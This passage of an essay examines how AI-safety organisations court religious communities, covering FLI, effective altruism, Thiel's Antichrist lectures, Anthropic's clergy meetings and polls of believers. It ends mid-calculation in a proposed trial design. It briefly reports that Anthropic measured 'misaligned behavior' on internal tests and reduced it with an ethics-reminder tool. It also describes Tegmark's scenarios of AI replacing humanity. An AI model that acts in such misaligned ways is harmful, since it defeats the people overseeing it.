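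The worst case is Sam Bankman-Fried, once effective altruism's best-known donor and an avowed utilitarian. In 2023 a jury convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from his customers. Leaders of the movement condemned him. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found it, had already written in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations that justify harmful acts by their good results are almost never correct in practice. His view is sincere and sensible, but a believer may notice that "almost never" still allows exceptions.

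The red lines that FLI asks religious groups to support are closer to those groups' ethics than to utilitarian ethics, because a red line holds even when crossing it looks attractive. Utilitarians can favor such rules too, because people calculate badly under pressure. But if the calculation clearly favored crossing a line, a utilitarian would want to move it, while some believers would still want to keep it where it is.

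Longtermism can offend believers for a different reason. A church that runs a food bank may hear that its work matters less than work for people who won't exist for thousands of years. But a Christian can accept much of effective altruism without longtermism. *All the Lives You Can Change*, a book reviewed in Thing of Things' *Christians and effective altruism*, introduces the movement's ideas to Christian readers and profiles Christians who did great good.

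#### Gods of men

Transhumanism is the most awkward subject for the Future of Life Institute. In its call for religious projects, the institute asks how religions should deal with Silicon Valley leaders who want to "make gods of men with AI power," to merge humans with machines, or to see a "successor species" replace us, and it expects a hostile answer.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, considered nearly all of these ideas in *Life 3.0* (2017), and with much more sympathy. By "Life 3.0" he means life that can redesign both its body and its mind. He describes a dozen possible futures. In one, ordinary people live alongside cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences. In another, people keep a superintelligence as an "enslaved god" and use its powers. In a third, AI replaces humanity, but gently enough that people see the machines as worthy descendants. Tegmark discusses the benefits and drawbacks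 of each and invites readers to decide what they want, without campaigning for any of them. He does hope that life will spread from Earth and flourish for billions of years.

A pastor who read the call and then the book could reasonably wonder whether FLI had changed its views or was only adjusting its message for a religious audience. FLI could fairly answer that describing a future is different from wanting it, and that Tegmark may have become warier for good reasons, since the companies were not racing to build AGI in 2017 as they are now. But FLI also helped fund the Salt Lake City conference where Carl Youngblood, head of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, spoke. An organization that regarded merging with machines as an outrage would probably not have wanted him there, even if the Latter-day Saint organizers chose the speakers.

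It seems more likely that FLI objects to people losing control, and to companies making these choices for everyone, than to transhumanism as such. A Buddhist or a Methodist could share this respectable position. But an Orthodox scholar who thinks that God forbids remaking human nature would be at most a temporary ally. Tegmark could clear this up by briefly saying which of his dozen futures he would now accept and under what conditions.

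### The argument that the movement is a religion

Journalists and scholars have for years compared AI's believers to religious believers. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) introduces a Religion News Service podcast about "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley. It treats the views of accelerationists, who want AI to arrive sooner, and doomers, who expect it to end in catastrophe, as belief systems of the same general kind. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* places effective altruism in a line of Bay Area spiritual experiments that includes the psychedelics of the 1970s and the Burning Man festival.

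Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, wrote the standard academic version, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found people in both who feel estranged in a world divided between good and bad, expect a new world to replace it, and hope to live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the purified body is a machine that holds a human mind.

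Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has also studied people who dread the machines that Geraci's subjects looked forward to. In a 2018 article she examined Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from a rationalist web forum in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. She compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

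A believer who wants to use this work against the safety movement needs an argument with several steps:

1. A movement is a religion if it tells its members where history is heading, what threatens them, what could save them and how to live. It doesn't need a temple.
2. The safety movement has a prophecy, that a mind far greater than ours may soon arrive.
3. It has an end time, because the arrival of that mind could kill everyone or change life beyond recognition.
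4. It has a possible savior, because the same mind, if people shape it correctly, could end disease and poverty and perhaps death.
5. It asks for devotion. Members choose careers because of the danger and give away part of their income.
6. The safety movement is therefore a religion.
7. People should worship God alone, so a believer should not support it.

The steps about prophecy and the end time accurately describe what many in the movement expect. But a prophet claims to have heard from God, while a forecaster gives reasons that other people can check and may change the date when the evidence changes. The step about a savior applies to only part of the movement. It fits people who hope to build a superintelligence that looks after us, but not campaigners who want nobody to build one. It also fits one of the futures in *Life 3.0* almost exactly. Tegmark calls it the "protector god," an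 AI that quietly makes people happier and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

The argument fails between steps 6 and 7 because "religion" means a source of purpose in step 6 and a rival object of worship in step 7. A movement can be the first without being the second. The opening definition is broad enough to cover the campaign against nuclear weapons, whose members also foresaw the end of the world and gave up careers to prevent it. Some scholars would call such movements implicitly religious, but many Catholics joined that campaign without worshiping anything except God.

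#### Whether the resemblance makes the forecast false

Even if the movement were a religion in every sense, its forecast could still be true. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities and the survivors form a peaceful world government. Like many religious accounts of the end of the world, the story has a catastrophe followed by a new age. A year later Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and by 1945 atomic bombs existed, though no world government has followed.

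The safety movement's resemblance to a religion is weak evidence that its forecasters are biased, because someone who finds purpose in an approaching disaster may look less hard for signs that it isn't coming. Some people who work on AI risk have avoided religious ideas because they feared that a wish for meaning would start to shape their predictions, and that critics would find them easier to dismiss. The best check is to ask a forecaster what evidence would make her less worried. If she can't think of any, the comparison with religion becomes much more damaging.

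The complaint about rival worship is just as strong if the forecast of extinction is true. A rabbi could accept the whole argument for it and still object that some people in the movement put their final hope in a machine, or treat survival as the highest good. Judaism, Christianity and Islam all honor martyrs, who thought some things mattered more than staying alive.

A safety organization can reply that people can accept a warning without sharing the hopes of the person who gives it. If a hydrologist who worships the river tells a village that it will flood on Thursday, the villagers should check his measurements and move their cattle, but they don't have to attend his ceremonies. An organization that asks only for limits on superintelligence is in the hydrologist's position, as long as it keeps promises of paradise out of its material and doesn't treat people who leave as traitors.

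The safety movement could also be more careful with the word "god." FLI uses it as an accusation when it writes of a "race to create AI gods," but the companies have used similar language about themselves. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI is trying to develop "magical intelligence in the sky," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. In the Mint column, Higgins thinks such talk makes some Christians doubt that they can trust AI's creators at all. A churchgoer who hears both a company and its critics talking about digital gods could easily decide that they share the same strange religion.

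### Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel makes a religious argument that is much more hostile to the safety movement. He thinks people who call for control of AI could prepare the way for the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian teaching gains power over the world before Christ returns. Thiel, a Christian who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September and October 2025. ACTS 17, a Christian group for technology workers, organized them. The lectures were off the record, but The Guardian and The Washington Post obtained recordings.

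Thiel relies on 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul warns that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety." Thiel reasons that a modern Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe, such as nuclear war, climate change or AI, and offering to prevent it. In his view, only a world government could stop dangerous research everywhere, so frightened people would accept one, and its leader would rule everyone. In the lectures he said that the Antichrist of our century would be a Luddite who wants to stop science, and he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

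Part of this argument makes sense without the Bible. Someone would have to monitor the largest computing centers to enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and an authority with that power could abuse it. FLI says it also fears concentrated power, so the concern is hard for it to dismiss.

The step from a treaty to a world government is much weaker. An international convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, and it has not led to a world government. But Thiel's defenders could answer that the convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would need more power than that convention has. The main question is how much more, and whether several governments could share it so that none could use it against the others.

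His description of the Antichrist fits the companies building AI at least as well. If superintelligence can do what its builders say, a company that controlled one would have a better chance of ruling the world than any regulator. And a few verses later, Paul tells the Thessalonians to stay awake and sober, not to stop worrying about danger.

Thiel has a financial interest in AI, since Palantir, which he co-founded, sells AI software to governments. He also knows the safety movement well because he was an early donor to Yudkowsky's research institute. Neither fact shows that his argument is wrong.

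It is unclear how many churchgoers have heard of the lectures, but millions know a similar story from the *Left Behind* novels, which have sold tens of millions of copies. In them, the Antichrist becomes secretary-general of the United Nations and promises peace. A pastor whose congregation grew up on those books may be wary of any letter that calls for a binding global treaty, as the September 2025 appeal to Pope Leo did. The safety organization should tell him in one paragraph what inspectors could look at, who could dismiss them and when their powers would end. If it can't, he has good reason to hesitate, regardless of his beliefs about the Antichrist.

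### Telling safety groups from AI companies

Many believers group safety organizations with AI companies, with some justification. Anthropic describes its work as safety and alignment, as the nonprofits do. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. David Zvi Kalman, who wrote FLI's essay on Jewish thought, also attended one of Anthropic's gatherings on religion. The Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026) quotes his hope that Silicon Valley will start to see religious wisdom as "a portal to humans."

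#### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities plans round tables in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi after its first in the series, held in New York in spring 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* reports that the aim is a set of principles, informed by many religions, that companies will follow. Joanna Shields, a partner in the project, argued that "regulation can't keep up with this" and that religious leaders have experience in keeping people morally safe. Shields used to work for Google and Facebook and, according to The Decoder, now runs a firm that advises governments and companies on AI.

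Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, said that religious communities have different priorities. Even if they agreed, it is unclear who would hold a company to a principle that it found expensive to follow.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a nonprofit that tests AI systems, called such efforts a distraction at best. She thinks companies hoped to find universal ethical principles, discovered there weren't any, and turned to religion to deal with the gray areas. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that the talks assume that AI will be built, when people should be asking "whether we want to be building these things at all." FLI asks nearly the same question about superintelligence.

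Boyd, FLI's liaison, made a more careful remark that reporters have sometimes shortened. He said "There's some aspect of PR to it," and that the companies had broken "too many people," but added that they were belatedly recognizing a moral obligation and that some of their members were asking in earnest. The Decoder quoted only the first half, so its readers would have thought him much more dismissive than he was.

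#### Anthropic's meetings

Anthropic has gone furthest in consulting clergy. About 15 Christian leaders spent two days with the company at the end of March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. They discussed how its chatbot, Claude, should answer people who are grieving or at risk, and whether an AI could be a "child of God."

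In *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, a Washington Post excerpt from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Brian Patrick Green recalls that some Christians invited to a gathering with Anthropic first wondered whether the company wanted political allies, since it was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Green found the staff "very sincere." According to the Cosmos Institute, Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, would not have said a year earlier that Anthropic cared about religious ethics, but its questions struck her as genuine. The institute counts more than a dozen such gatherings.

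A two-day meeting in April included rabbis, Buddhist teachers and investors. In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and a Baha'i, describes a guest who had told Claude to take all the time it needed. Claude replied with something close to gratitude for the chance to be rather than to produce. Nicholas writes that the room went quiet. She thought the reply reflected something many traditions teach about unhurried time. Someone who already feared that AI could become a rival object of worship would find the scene alarming, because a group that included clergy had fallen silent at a chatbot's reply.

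Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) explains why the company has talked with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it wants to learn how good character forms and doesn't want to fit its models to any one tradition. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Staff then gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task, and they reported markedly less misaligned behavior on several internal tests. They didn't yet know whether the reminder helped or just the pause, and they had not published the figures.

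This is some evidence that the meetings aren't only publicity, although that session seems to have relied more on psychology than religion. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its guests could persuade the company to delay or cancel a model.

Anthropic staff also go to church events. Deseret News reports that Chloe Lubinski, a Christian and a spiritual director at Anthropic, took part in a session on how to respond to AI with courage and faith rather than fear, at a 2026 summit in Nashville for four Protestant denominations with about 12 million members. A churchgoer who attended that session and then a talk by the Alliance for Secure AI would have met two friendly visitors concerned about the dangers of AI, only one of whom works for a company that builds it.

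#### The report on Anthropic and the Vatican

On September 29, 2026, The New York Times published a report by Elizabeth Dias that made these meetings look worse. *NYT*, a critical account of the report in the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo, says that since the fall of 2025 Anthropic had held private meetings and calls with religious scholars to raise the possibility that Claude "might be conscious or have moral status." Many of the scholars had signed nondisclosure agreements.

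The Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah saw Pope Leo's encyclical a few days before its launch in May, according to the same account. Leo had written that artificial intelligences "do not feel joy or pain." Olah proposed withdrawing from the event but attended in the end. Two participants told the Times that he and his team privately urged the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously, but Leo did not change the text.

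The News International's *Could AI be conscious?* reports that Anthropic declined to discuss the conversations. Only part of Olah's side is available. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* reports that he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. Playtech's *Anthropic a încercat să convingă Vaticanul că AI-ul ar putea avea conștiință*, a Romanian summary, adds that he does not claim AI is conscious, only that the question is open. According to the same summary, the nondisclosure agreements covered unpublished research the company had shown its guests.

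These details make the story less sinister than some of the headlines suggest. Companies often ask visitors to keep unpublished research private, and Green, Sullivan, Kalman and Nicholas have all spoken or written about the meetings they attended. Olah also raised the subject in public, saying in his speech at the launch that his team had found internal states in the models that work like joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant. But Anthropic's account of its religious dialogues, published six days before the launch, doesn't mention consciousness, so a bishop who had relied on it would have been surprised by what the Times reported.

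Anthropic's hospitality also drew criticism. An executive took one group of religious thinkers to an expensive restaurant, and participants received a coffee mug and a bound copy of the document that sets out Claude's values. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that the company had been "wining & dining them to the max." But Charles Camosy, the best-documented guest, was not won over. He began as a skeptic, left his talks with Olah with more questions than answers, and decided firmly after speaking to colleagues that Claude is not conscious.

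Letters from Leo objects that a conscious machine would be a moral agent, so people could blame it for a mistaken air strike and excuse the government and the contractors. But being conscious doesn't make something a moral agent, since dogs are conscious and we don't hold them morally responsible. Still, a company could try to use this excuse, and believers are right to watch for it.

Olah told the Vatican audience that every AI laboratory works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, including money, geopolitics and pride. In ABC Color's *La IA necesita voces morales, dice el cofundador de Anthropic* (2026), he asks for informed critics and for moral voices that those pressures cannot sway. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican*, replied that Anthropic "appears to want it both ways," building powerful AI while asking others to restrain it. Olah's request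 was a good one, but critics can't easily do that job if they have signed agreements not to discuss what they saw.

#### How a safety group can keep its distance

Machine consciousness is a separate subject from extinction, and the Vatican's position on it suits most safety organizations because it leaves people free to switch off a dangerous system. FLI's call for religious projects even describes machines as lacking a soul, though FLI is secular. But a deacon who skims the news may remember only that people who talk about AI safety tried to change the pope's mind.

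Rival companies have quickly distanced themselves from religious claims about AI. Altman posted that he was "very uncomfortable" with people who attribute "religious force" to AI models, and called it a safety issue. His company, OpenAI, also sent representatives to the round table in New York, so a similar post from a nonprofit would do little to set it apart from the industry.

FLI would do better to disclose its ties to the AI industry before anyone asks. It could list Tallinn's investment in Anthropic next to its criticism of the company. It could also say whether it takes money from any AI developer, and which of its religious partners advise one. It could then name something it wants that Anthropic does not.

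This became harder in September 2026, when the heads of the largest companies began calling for a slowdown. A safety organization would look foolish if it didn't welcome those calls, but a pastor can reasonably ask what it still wants that Anthropic's Dario Amodei doesn't. An organization that wants nobody to build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe has a clear answer, because Anthropic has slowed some of its work but is still building.

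## Judging whether the outreach works

A safety organization can easily tell its donors how many bishops came to a meeting, but finding out whether any of them changed their minds, or whether their churches then did anything differently, is much harder. The results below run from the weakest evidence of success to the strongest.

| Result | Evidence so far | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Events held | Plenty, with dates and places | Mostly the organizers |
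| Statements issued | Plenty, but churches would have issued many of them anyway | Religious bodies and journalists |
| Members' beliefs | Polls that find worry about AI, often about its place in religion | Research firms |
| Members' actions | Some by church leaders, very little by ordinary members | Churches and journalists |
| Changes in law or company conduct | One victory in Congress with many possible causes | Campaigners and journalists |

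### Events and statements

Holding an event shows only that people attended. In October 2026 the National Council of the Churches of Christ in the USA, which has 37 member denominations, held a breakfast round table on faith and AI in Philadelphia. At the same gathering, its governing board approved four statements, on religious freedom, a livestreamed execution, Cuba and voting, but none on AI, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026). The council plans a longer meeting on technology in early 2027, so the breakfast may still lead to something.

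A statement is better evidence, because a religious body has to agree on the words. But churches were already writing about AI for their own reasons. Mobley (2025), in *AI*, summarized what the main American denominations and some others had said by December 2025. The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America had just published a report on bias, secrecy and the difficulty of regulating a fast-moving technology. The Episcopal Church had a task force on AI and intellectual property, the United Methodists were mostly positive, and the Presbyterian Church in America had said nothing. None of Mobley's summaries mentions losing control of AI, so a church that raises it may have heard about it elsewhere.

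A simple count of statements would also include some that reject the safety argument. Swiss Catholic, Protestant and evangelical leaders issued joint guidelines on AI in October 2026, after a consultation that drew more than 200 comments. The Pillar's *Concern for humanity, relationships drives Swiss religious leaders’ AI guidelines* reports that the leaders rejected stories of both "salvation" and "doom." They thought the deepest danger was that people would voluntarily give up their freedom and responsibility, rather than that machines would become too capable.

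### What polls of believers show

| Pollster and date | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeway Research, September 2025 | 1,200 US Protestant churchgoers, online | 61% concerned about AI's influence on Christianity |
| Barna Group, November and December 2025 | 1,514 US adults and 442 Protestant pastors | 83% of practicing Christians and 94% of pastors worried that AI could misinterpret Scripture |
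| Grey Matter Research and Infinity Concepts | 1,039 US evangelicals | About 70% concerned about the future because of AI |

The Lifeway figure, from Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity, Study Finds*, is 67% among people with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. These numbers may not reflect concern about the risks that safety organizations work on, because the survey question was about AI's influence on Christianity. A churchgoer who worries about sermons written by ChatGPT would say she was concerned, even if she had never heard of superintelligence.

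Lifeway also asked churchgoers whether a sermon applying biblical principles to AI would be worthwhile, and 42% were in favor and 43% against. About half of those under 50 wanted one, but only a third of those 65 and over. In a separate phone poll of 1,003 Protestant pastors, 18% said they were avoiding AI and another 20% were ignoring it. An organization that relies on pastors to raise the subject will therefore find many who would rather not, and congregations divided about whether they should.

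Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* reports that 48% of practicing Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, while 73% feared that relying on it could make people lose their faith. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, called the data "genuinely confounding." Practicing Christians trusted AI more than their pastors did, so a survey of pastors is a poor substitute for a survey of their congregations.

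Barna did the research with Gloo, which provides technology to churches. A Gloo executive responded to the findings by urging pastors to choose AI tools "aligned to God's word," according to The Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026). Gloo's business may help explain why so many of the questions are about using AI for Bible study, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The sample of pastors is also small, at 442. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, and Barna's quotas for church size, denomination and region can add further error.

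The Grey Matter poll comes closest to the safety organizations' concern. Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals* reports that about seven in ten evangelicals considered AI dangerous. But "dangerous" could mean a chatbot that harms a child, a weapon, or a machine that kills everyone. The vast majority also thought AI was a tool that people could use for good or evil, which is roughly what FLI's partners said in Abuja before they began to oppose AGI.

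None of these figures measures how many believers want to stop superintelligence, and they include little information about Catholics, Jews, Muslims or Hindus. The Lifeway and Barna polls are still useful as a record of opinion before September 2026, when company heads began calling for a slowdown. If a later poll finds more concern, the news will be a more likely cause than a few dozen workshops.

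### Forty interviews, or forty-eight

Nina Lutz, the doctoral student who told Chow that religious people found the rush to develop AI "really concerning," did her interviews during an internship at Microsoft Research, according to AI and Faith. Chow writes that she interviewed 40 faith leaders, while *Good Faith Design* (Lutz, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 48 people from 11 faiths. The figures may differ because they come from different stages of the project or because one is based on a narrower definition of a leader.

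Fewer than a third of the 48 interviewees were clergy, monks or chaplains, going by the paper's descriptions. The others included professors, policy analysts, three venture investors and a Buddhist AI safety researcher. Lutz found 20 of the 48 by cold email, 22 through professional and faith groups her team had access to, and six through her academic contacts. Most interviews lasted around an hour and a half. She asked how religion and technology appeared in people's lives, what religious and technological institutions could learn from each other, and what people wanted from technology and its makers.

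Her questions weren't about catastrophe, so they probably didn't prompt the complaints about speed. Those complaints are good evidence that thoughtful religious people have this worry even when no safety organization is present. But people who already work on religion and technology are the most likely to have it, and a sample of 48 of them can't show how common it is among ordinary worshippers. The paper's recommendations also favor better design more than a halt. Lutz and her colleagues propose six values for designers (wonder, humility, space, embodiedness, community and eternity).

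### Religious messengers and climate change

It is unclear whether a pastor is more persuasive than a computer scientist about the risk of losing control of AI. Research on climate change gives some idea of how persuasive religious messengers can be, though it doesn't address AI.

In a 2017 paper, the communication researcher Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues described an experiment with about 1,200 Americans. Participants randomly chosen to see a photograph of Pope Francis before answering questions about climate change were more likely to consider it a moral issue. Random assignment makes the design strong, but the result is modest because people answered moments after seeing the photograph, and the effect may not last.

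In 2016, Nan Li and colleagues compared two national surveys of nearly 1,400 people each, one from just before Pope Francis published his 2015 encyclical on the environment and one from just after. Knowing about the encyclical was not associated with more concern about climate change overall. People who knew about it were more divided along political lines, and conservative Catholics who disagreed with the pope tended to decide that he wasn't credible on the subject. This was not an experiment, and people who follow papal news differ from people who don't, so the encyclical may not have caused these differences. But the study suggests that believers won't always adopt their leader's view, and that some may think less of the leader instead.

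AI could easily go the same way. In September 2026 Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax," according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*. A pastor who repeats that alarm to a congregation that admires Trump risks some of his standing, and a safety organization should find out whether that happens. Safety organizations have one advantage over climate campaigners, because many churchgoers probably have no firm opinion about superintelligence yet.

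### What churches and their members have done

The US Catholic bishops have acted more visibly than any other American religious body. On September 16, 2026, about seven technology experts from four companies briefed roughly 30 bishops for two and a half hours, according to The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026). More than a dozen of the bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask members of Congress for AI safeguards and laws to protect children online. The bishops' conference also set up an AI task force under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose.

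In November the bishops changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions also use. WPXI's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026) reports that the conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person." Selling shares under that rule would be stronger evidence of the bishops' conviction than any letter, because it could cost them money. But the rule is vague enough that they might never have to sell any.

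Safety nonprofits don't appear in these accounts. Cantú said that Pope Leo had "given the Church marching orders," and the experts who briefed the bishops came from companies. An organization that had spent years talking to Catholics might feel that its work had made the bishops more receptive, but it would need evidence, such as a bishop's statement to that effect.

Much less is known about ordinary members. Sol (2026), in *Conscientious AI objectors*, writes that human resources staff are preparing for employees who ask, on religious grounds, not to use AI at work. The number of such requests would be a good measure of how seriously members object to using AI, since an employee who makes one risks annoying the boss, but it wouldn't show whether they care about superintelligence. The curriculum pilots showed mainly that groups wanted longer discussions.

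### The letter against preemption

In November 2025, ARI publicized a letter in which 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to use the annual defense bill to block state AI laws. It is unclear who organized the letter. Chow reports that members of the Faith Family Technology network wrote and circulated letters from faith leaders against preemption that year, but doesn't say whether this was one of them. Michael Toscano, who co-runs the network, works at the Institute for Family Studies, which has a grant from FLI.

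As the signatories wanted, the defense bill that Congress passed in December left state AI laws alone. But on December 11, before the bill became law, Trump signed an executive order targeting those laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them, and asked officials to propose a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states kept theirs, but they now had to expect lawsuits.

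The letter may have helped in Congress, but preemption already faced broad opposition. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Opponents of the new attempt included dozens of state attorneys general, child-safety groups, many Democrats, and Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. The bill would probably have come out the same way without the letter.

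Faith leaders could also claim part of the credit for the July vote. The National Association of Evangelicals says it urged congressional leaders to oppose the moratorium, and it lists its public letter to them as dated June 26, 2025, days before the vote. The margin of 98 votes makes it very unlikely that any one group was decisive. Several groups together may have been, but it is hard to divide the credit among them.

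Some of the pressures that seemed separate were also connected. Chow reports that the Faith Family Technology network was in private contact with the team behind Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, a leading conservative voice against the moratorium. A senator who heard from both pastors and Bannon's listeners may therefore have been hearing from the same campaign. If so, the clergy's signatures had less influence than they appear to have had, though the network as a whole had more than its letters suggest.

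The executive order contains one possible sign of religious influence. The federal law it asks for is supposed to leave state child-safety laws in place, and child protection was the cause Christian leaders had pressed hardest, but parents' groups and state officials had pressed for it too. ARI could learn more by asking a dozen congressional aides, in confidence, which letters their member had read and whether any of them changed a decision. The best evidence would be a legislator who supported preemption in October, then told an aide that the clergy had changed their mind, and opposed it in December.

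### Who can take credit for the evangelicals' policy statement

The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026. Its president, Walter Kim, had signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence a year earlier. The association lists a podcast with Max Tegmark among its resources, but introduces him as an MIT professor without mentioning FLI. These connections might lead FLI to take some credit for the policy statement, whether or not its outreach contributed.

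But others could also claim credit for the new policy. Kim had signed the joint statement at the American Security Foundation's event in Rome, and evangelicals had their own teaching on AI well before either event. Tim Higgins mentions the policy in the column Mint published but doesn't quote it. The policy's wording is the best place to look for influence, because each possible source has its own phrases or concerns.

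| If the policy statement contains | The likeliest source is |
|---|---|
| A ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" and public support | FLI, or the appeal to Pope Leo that Tegmark helped write |
| The same ban until superintelligence is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public" | The Rome statement |
| Accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and human dignity as a set of principles | The Rome statement |
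| The image of God, and human responsibility for what machines decide | Evangelical teaching |
| State AI laws, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that harm the young | The association's own lobbying in 2025 |

The comparison can mislead in two ways. The National Association of Evangelicals at first called the text that Kim signed the "Rome Call for AI Ethics," which is the name of a different document that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and others signed in 2020. Anyone who relied on that name would check the wrong principles. Matching phrases are also weaker evidence of FLI's influence than they used to be. A spokeswoman for the Swiss bishops told The Pillar that the churches there had used AI tools to analyze existing statements and refine their own wording, and a chatbot can reproduce phrases from FLI's statements for a church that has never heard of FLI.

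A religious statement about keeping AI under human control would be very weak evidence that the outreach worked, because some religious leaders already held that view in 2019. That year, about 65 evangelical leaders signed a statement of principles from the Southern Baptists' Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, five years before FLI published its first essay by a religious writer. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI*, the signers denied that any technology should ever be used to "usurp or subvert" the dominion that God gave to humanity alone, or that people could hand over their moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created." Southern Baptists passed a resolution on AI in 2023, and their leaders met again in April 2026 to draft another statement, on AI in ministry, as Baptist Press reports.

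Kim's summaries suggest that the Rome meeting influenced him more than FLI did. In his op-ed, he lists the five principles from Rome as "the moral architecture of the AI age," and the National Association of Evangelicals used the same five when it reported on the Athens summit. The red line on superintelligence isn't one of them, although the Rome signatories had agreed to it. Kim also writes that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake," which a safety organization that wants a ban is unlikely to have suggested.

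Without any outreach, the association would very probably still have issued a policy on AI that year. It had been lobbying on the subject since at least June 2025. The Presbyterians had held their summit in August, the Catholic bishops had formed their task force in September, and there was alarming news about AI agents at the time. If outreach contributed anything, it was most likely a passage on superintelligence. FLI can fairly claim some influence if the policy statement has such a passage in FLI's words or uses the phrase "smarter-than-human machines," which The Christian Post quoted from the May 2025 letter to Trump, but it should claim none otherwise.

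#### The encyclical

FLI would have a weaker claim to credit for Pope Leo's encyclical of May 2026, although Tegmark had spoken at the Vatican and helped write an appeal to the pope. The Church's own teaching explains most of the encyclical. Leo took his name from Leo XIII, who wrote *Rerum Novarum* in 1891 about workers in the industrial revolution. The new pope explained this to the cardinals within days of his election in May 2025, four months before the appeal reached him, and called AI the new industrial revolution. Sol notes that Leo's encyclical cites *Rerum Novarum*.

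The Vatican had also published a long document on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, under Pope Francis in January 2025. Mobley describes it as the most comprehensive text from any Christian group at the time, with guidance on work, health care, education, war and more. Its passage on weapons mentions researchers who fear that such technology could threaten the survival of humanity. Tegmark had spoken at the Vatican three months earlier, but newspapers around the world had reported this fear since 2023, so the Vatican could have learned of it from them.

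To show that it influenced the encyclical, a safety organization would have to find a passage that Catholic teaching doesn't explain, such as one repeating the appeal's test of scientific agreement and public consent. A warning that machines may degrade workers wouldn't show influence, because popes have given such warnings for more than a century. The US bishops also took up AI quickly. In 2025 they wrote to Congress about its effects on families, labor, war and the environment, and USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* shows that they already cited Leo as their reason.

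### A trial that a safety organization could afford

An organization that teaches congregations can estimate the effect of its course by offering it to all of them and choosing at random which go first. The congregations still waiting show what would have happened without the course. Alarming AI news would reach both groups, so it wouldn't spoil the comparison.

1. Find congregations that want the course and will accept either date. Let people sign up before anyone knows which date their congregation will get, so that the date can't affect who joins.
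2. Have an outside pollster survey everyone who signed up. People tend to give their teacher the answers they think the teacher wants.
3. Pair congregations of the same religion and similar size, and toss a coin in each pair to decide which goes first. Treat two churches that share a pastor as one.
4. Teach the early group.
5. Three months after the course ends, survey everyone in both groups again, including people who dropped out. Leaving out the dropouts would make the course look better than it was.
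6. Teach the late group.

The main question might be "Should governments forbid companies to build AI far smarter than people until most scientists agree that people could control it?", with "yes," "no" and "not sure" as answers. The survey should also include a question about protecting children from chatbots, since the course may change opinions on that but not on the main question. A question about how far people trust their pastor on public issues would show whether the course reduced that trust. To measure action, the pollster could invite everyone to a local public meeting on AI and count who comes.

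#### How many congregations

Suppose 40% of people in the waiting congregations would answer yes at the second survey, and the organization wants to be able to detect a rise to 55% in the taught ones. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that is. (These two risks produce the 7.84 in the formula.) If everybody's answers were independent, each group would need about 170 people:

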